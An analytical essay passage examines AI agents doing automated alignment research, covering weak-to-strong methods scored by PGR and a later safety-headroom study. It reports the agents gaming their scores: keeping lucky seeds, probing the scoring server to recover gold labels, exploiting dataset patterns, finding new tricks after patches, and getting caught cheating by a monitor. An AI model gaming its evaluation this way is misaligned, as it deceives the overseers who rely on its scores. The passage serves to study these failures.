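One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined CCS, the unsupervised probe that looks for consistent answers in a model's activations, with an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trying out random changes to its weights. The agent trained 16 students, each in four steps:

1. It showed the strong model every pair of replies in both orders, trained a CCS probe on each layer, and kept the layer with the lowest loss. To decide which of the probe's two groups meant "the first reply is better", the agent chose the reading that agreed with most of the weak labels.
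2. It resampled the training data. If the probe and the weak label agreed on a pair, the pair's weight was the higher of their two confidences. If they disagreed, it was a small fraction of the lower one.
3. It fine-tuned the student for one pass on the resampled data, using the supervisor's probabilities.
4. It made a random change to the fine-tuned weights, then the opposite change, and compared the two versions on 200 training pairs without labels. It moved the weights towards the version with the higher fitness and repeated the process.

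The fitness is an average over pairs of:

fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

p is the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and q is its probability that B is better when B comes first. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the student prefers A in either order, and its fitness is 0.8. If p and q are both 0.9, the student prefers whichever reply comes first, and its fitness is 0.16. But a student that prefers the worse reply just as strongly in both orders also gets 0.8, because the fitness measures consistency and confidence, not whether the student is right.

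At test time, the agent averaged each student's answers over the two orders, then pooled the 16 students' averages, leaving out the highest and lowest 15%.

The weak labels matter in the first three steps, where they set the probe's direction, help select the data and provide the training targets. The supervisor has a similar role in Yao and colleagues' theory, where it chooses one end of a direction the model has already found. The last training step makes the student's existing predictions more confident and consistent, much as the confidence loss does. Removing a bias towards the first reply and averaging 16 students make the answers more reliable but add no new information about the supervisor's preferences.

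### Correcting the weak labels with the student's own opinion

A second method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates which reply is better by weighing the supervisor's label against the strong model's own view:

1. The agent prompts the untrained strong model to choose between the two replies, for example with three wordings and in both orders. The differences between its log-probabilities for A and B are its zero-shot margins, and they give a starting probability, or prior, that A is better.
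2. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each pair. The clues are the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the weak label. It fits this estimate to the weak labels without any gold labels.
3. It combines the prior with the weak label using Bayes' rule.
4. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities, then uses the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again and recompute the probabilities. It does this twice.

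Suppose the strong model's margins give A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on pairs like this one, the chance that A is better becomes:

(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The training label then favours B. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time on such pairs, the same calculation gives 0.66, so the label favours A. At 50%, the weak label has no effect and the strong model's prior of 0.7 becomes the label.

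Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the student trains on its own earlier predictions, which helps if they are usually right. But the method takes disagreement with the strong model as one sign that the supervisor is unreliable, so it could mistake a deliberate exception for an error. The manager's rule that complaints from hospitals are urgent is one such exception. Much of this gain is therefore elicitation, and it would be smaller for a student whose initial predictions were poor.

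### Points from neither the supervisor nor the student

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without using the supervisor or the student's abilities. The table shows each method's source of information about the right answers.

| Method | Source of information |
|---|---|
| Consistency probe and evolution strategy | The student's activations and the weak labels |
| Bayesian correction of the labels | The student's zero-shot answers and the weak labels |
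| Picking the most frequent answer to a maths problem | The other solutions in the dataset |
| Grouping code by the model that wrote it | Differences in accuracy between those models |
| Running the code on unit tests | The test results |
| Keeping the luckiest random seeds | The gold labels, through the returned scores |
| Changing one prediction and resubmitting | The gold labels, through the returned scores |

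The most frequent answer to a maths problem was often the correct one. In a test where the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, always picking the most frequent answer would give a PGR of 1 if it was right 80% of the time, without weak labels or any skill at maths. For the code task, Wen and colleagues had collected programs from many models so that one model's style would not give away the answers. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them and which groups contained more correct code.

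Choosing lucky seeds is a common problem that repetition makes worse. If a method's PGR varies across random seeds with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs would score about 0.93 even though the method had not improved. In an extreme case, an agent picked the best model from many seeds, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

The agents could also work out gold labels from the server's scores. Changing one yes/no prediction and seeing whether PGR rises or falls shows which answer is correct. If, for example, the test has 1,000 items and the gap is 20 points, each item is worth 0.005 of PGR. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure of, which in this example could add at most 0.025. But about 1,000 submissions would reveal every label, and a submission with every answer right would have a PGR of (100 − 60) ÷ 20, or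 2.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. The agents also worked mainly on the chat task, which Wen and colleagues chose because it resisted shortcuts better than maths and code. The 0.97 is therefore unlikely to come from counting answers or running code, but the selection effect of unlimited submissions still applies to it.

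Researchers can discard results that game PGR, as they can with any metric, but they have to find out where each gain came from, because PGR does not show it. Wen and colleagues object to the shortcuts on maths and code because these used neither weak supervision nor the strong model's latent capabilities. They count elicitation as a success, and say that they considered methods "with or without leveraging generalization" from the weak labels. By that standard, the evolution step is legitimate although it uses no labels. Someone who wanted PGR to measure how well a student follows its supervisor would have to exclude that step too, and a score of 0.93 would not show whether a method had used it.

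### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods found on chat to maths and code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where it scored about double the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which are much weaker on code. Its PGR was thus higher where the strong model already knew more, as the elicitation reading predicts.

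An unfamiliar test doesn't necessarily reveal shortcuts. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the less familiar tests, perhaps because those tests contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several domains and then testing their methods on entirely new datasets.

Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people found helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's zero-shot margins, which were too weak to correct many labels. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the strong model gives A a 52% chance and a supervisor that is right 80% of the time chooses B, the corrected probability of A is 0.21, compared with 0.20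 from the weak label alone. The student would therefore train on almost the same labels with or without the correction.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's opinions properly. They had asked it to answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning first. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the method works only if people get this step right for each new model.

Wen and colleagues identify the method that failed in Anthropic's production trial as the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore gives no evidence either way about the method that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, though, reported that the effect vanished when Anthropic applied the best method to its own model, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the "most effective" one.

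### The case for a score that agents can optimise

Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Agents can run hundreds of experiments only if grading is fast and automatic, and PGR provides a score for every attempt. If the agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge work with no clear measure of success, such as planning a research project. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations.

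This is a good defence of PGR as a target for finding methods. It is weakest at the last step, which goes from tasks with gold labels to tasks without them. Both methods above work only if the student's own opinions are good, and a high PGR on chat is little evidence that its opinions about research plans are good.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this gap affects automated alignment research generally. Developers can't deploy a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to see how it behaves, so they have to use substitute measures. People must then judge whether an agent has improved the underlying property or only raised the metric. The paper places the Anthropic experiment at an early stage of automation, when people still set the targets and do most of that judging. Later, agents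 might invent metrics like PGR themselves. Because training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Anthropic's experiment supports the first part of this argument. The researchers could recognise the shortcuts because they could understand them. Choosing the most common answer, for example, is an obvious trick once someone points it out. They say that the agents' ideas are still understandable and take far less time to check than to invent. But they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers optimise only for outcomes.

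### Safety headroom closed

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a target closer to what people usually mean by alignment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and complying with jailbreaks. Their score, safety headroom closed, uses neither a weak supervisor nor a ceiling model:

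safety headroom closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents maximised the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of headroom closed. Headroom is the gap between a model's score before training and a perfect score of 1. If a model refuses 40% of harmful requests before training and 85% afterwards, it has closed 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%, of the headroom. If a model closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary mean is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is 0.

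This score avoids several of PGR's problems. Its zero point is the untrained model, so good behaviour that was there before training doesn't count towards it. A badly trained ceiling can't inflate it. It also measures how a model behaves, for instance when someone pressures it to lie, whereas the April experiment measured only how well a model judges replies, solutions and code.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods usually did well on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an audit in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so the gains in the April experiment, where agents optimised a single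 number on a single task, may not generalise either.

The agents beat the best proposals from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each agent result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

The agents achieved these gains mainly by using the target models' own outputs, which appeared in about 74% of their methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The model could write such answers, so it could already behave well, and training made it do so more often. This is elicitation and, by Leike's definition, also alignment.

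Without a ceiling model, though, the score can't show how much of the remaining misbehaviour a model could avoid. Suppose a model goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark for admitting uncertainty, closing half of the headroom. It might be unable to do better because it can't tell which of its other answers are doubtful, or it might be able to reach 100%. A trained ceiling would help to separate these cases. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.05, since it might lack the ability altogether, but that rule can't detect a partial lack of ability.

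The score also depends on what the benchmarks contain. All three deception benchmarks come from one source, MASK, and the hidden test for power seeking uses new games from a benchmark the agents had optimised for. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare. Chen and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

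Training can also damage abilities that the safety benchmarks don't measure. The researchers rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's results on general knowledge, maths or instruction-following, but this check could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner concluded that the methods preserved general capabilities, although their summary said "largely preserving". The newer version adds "largely" to the conclusion, and its title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

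A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though it may have missed some. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The agents could not see test examples, and a separate monitor had to approve their code before it ran, which may have limited cheating.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had chosen the data by their effect on that same audit, so the 65% is not an independent test of how well the model behaves.
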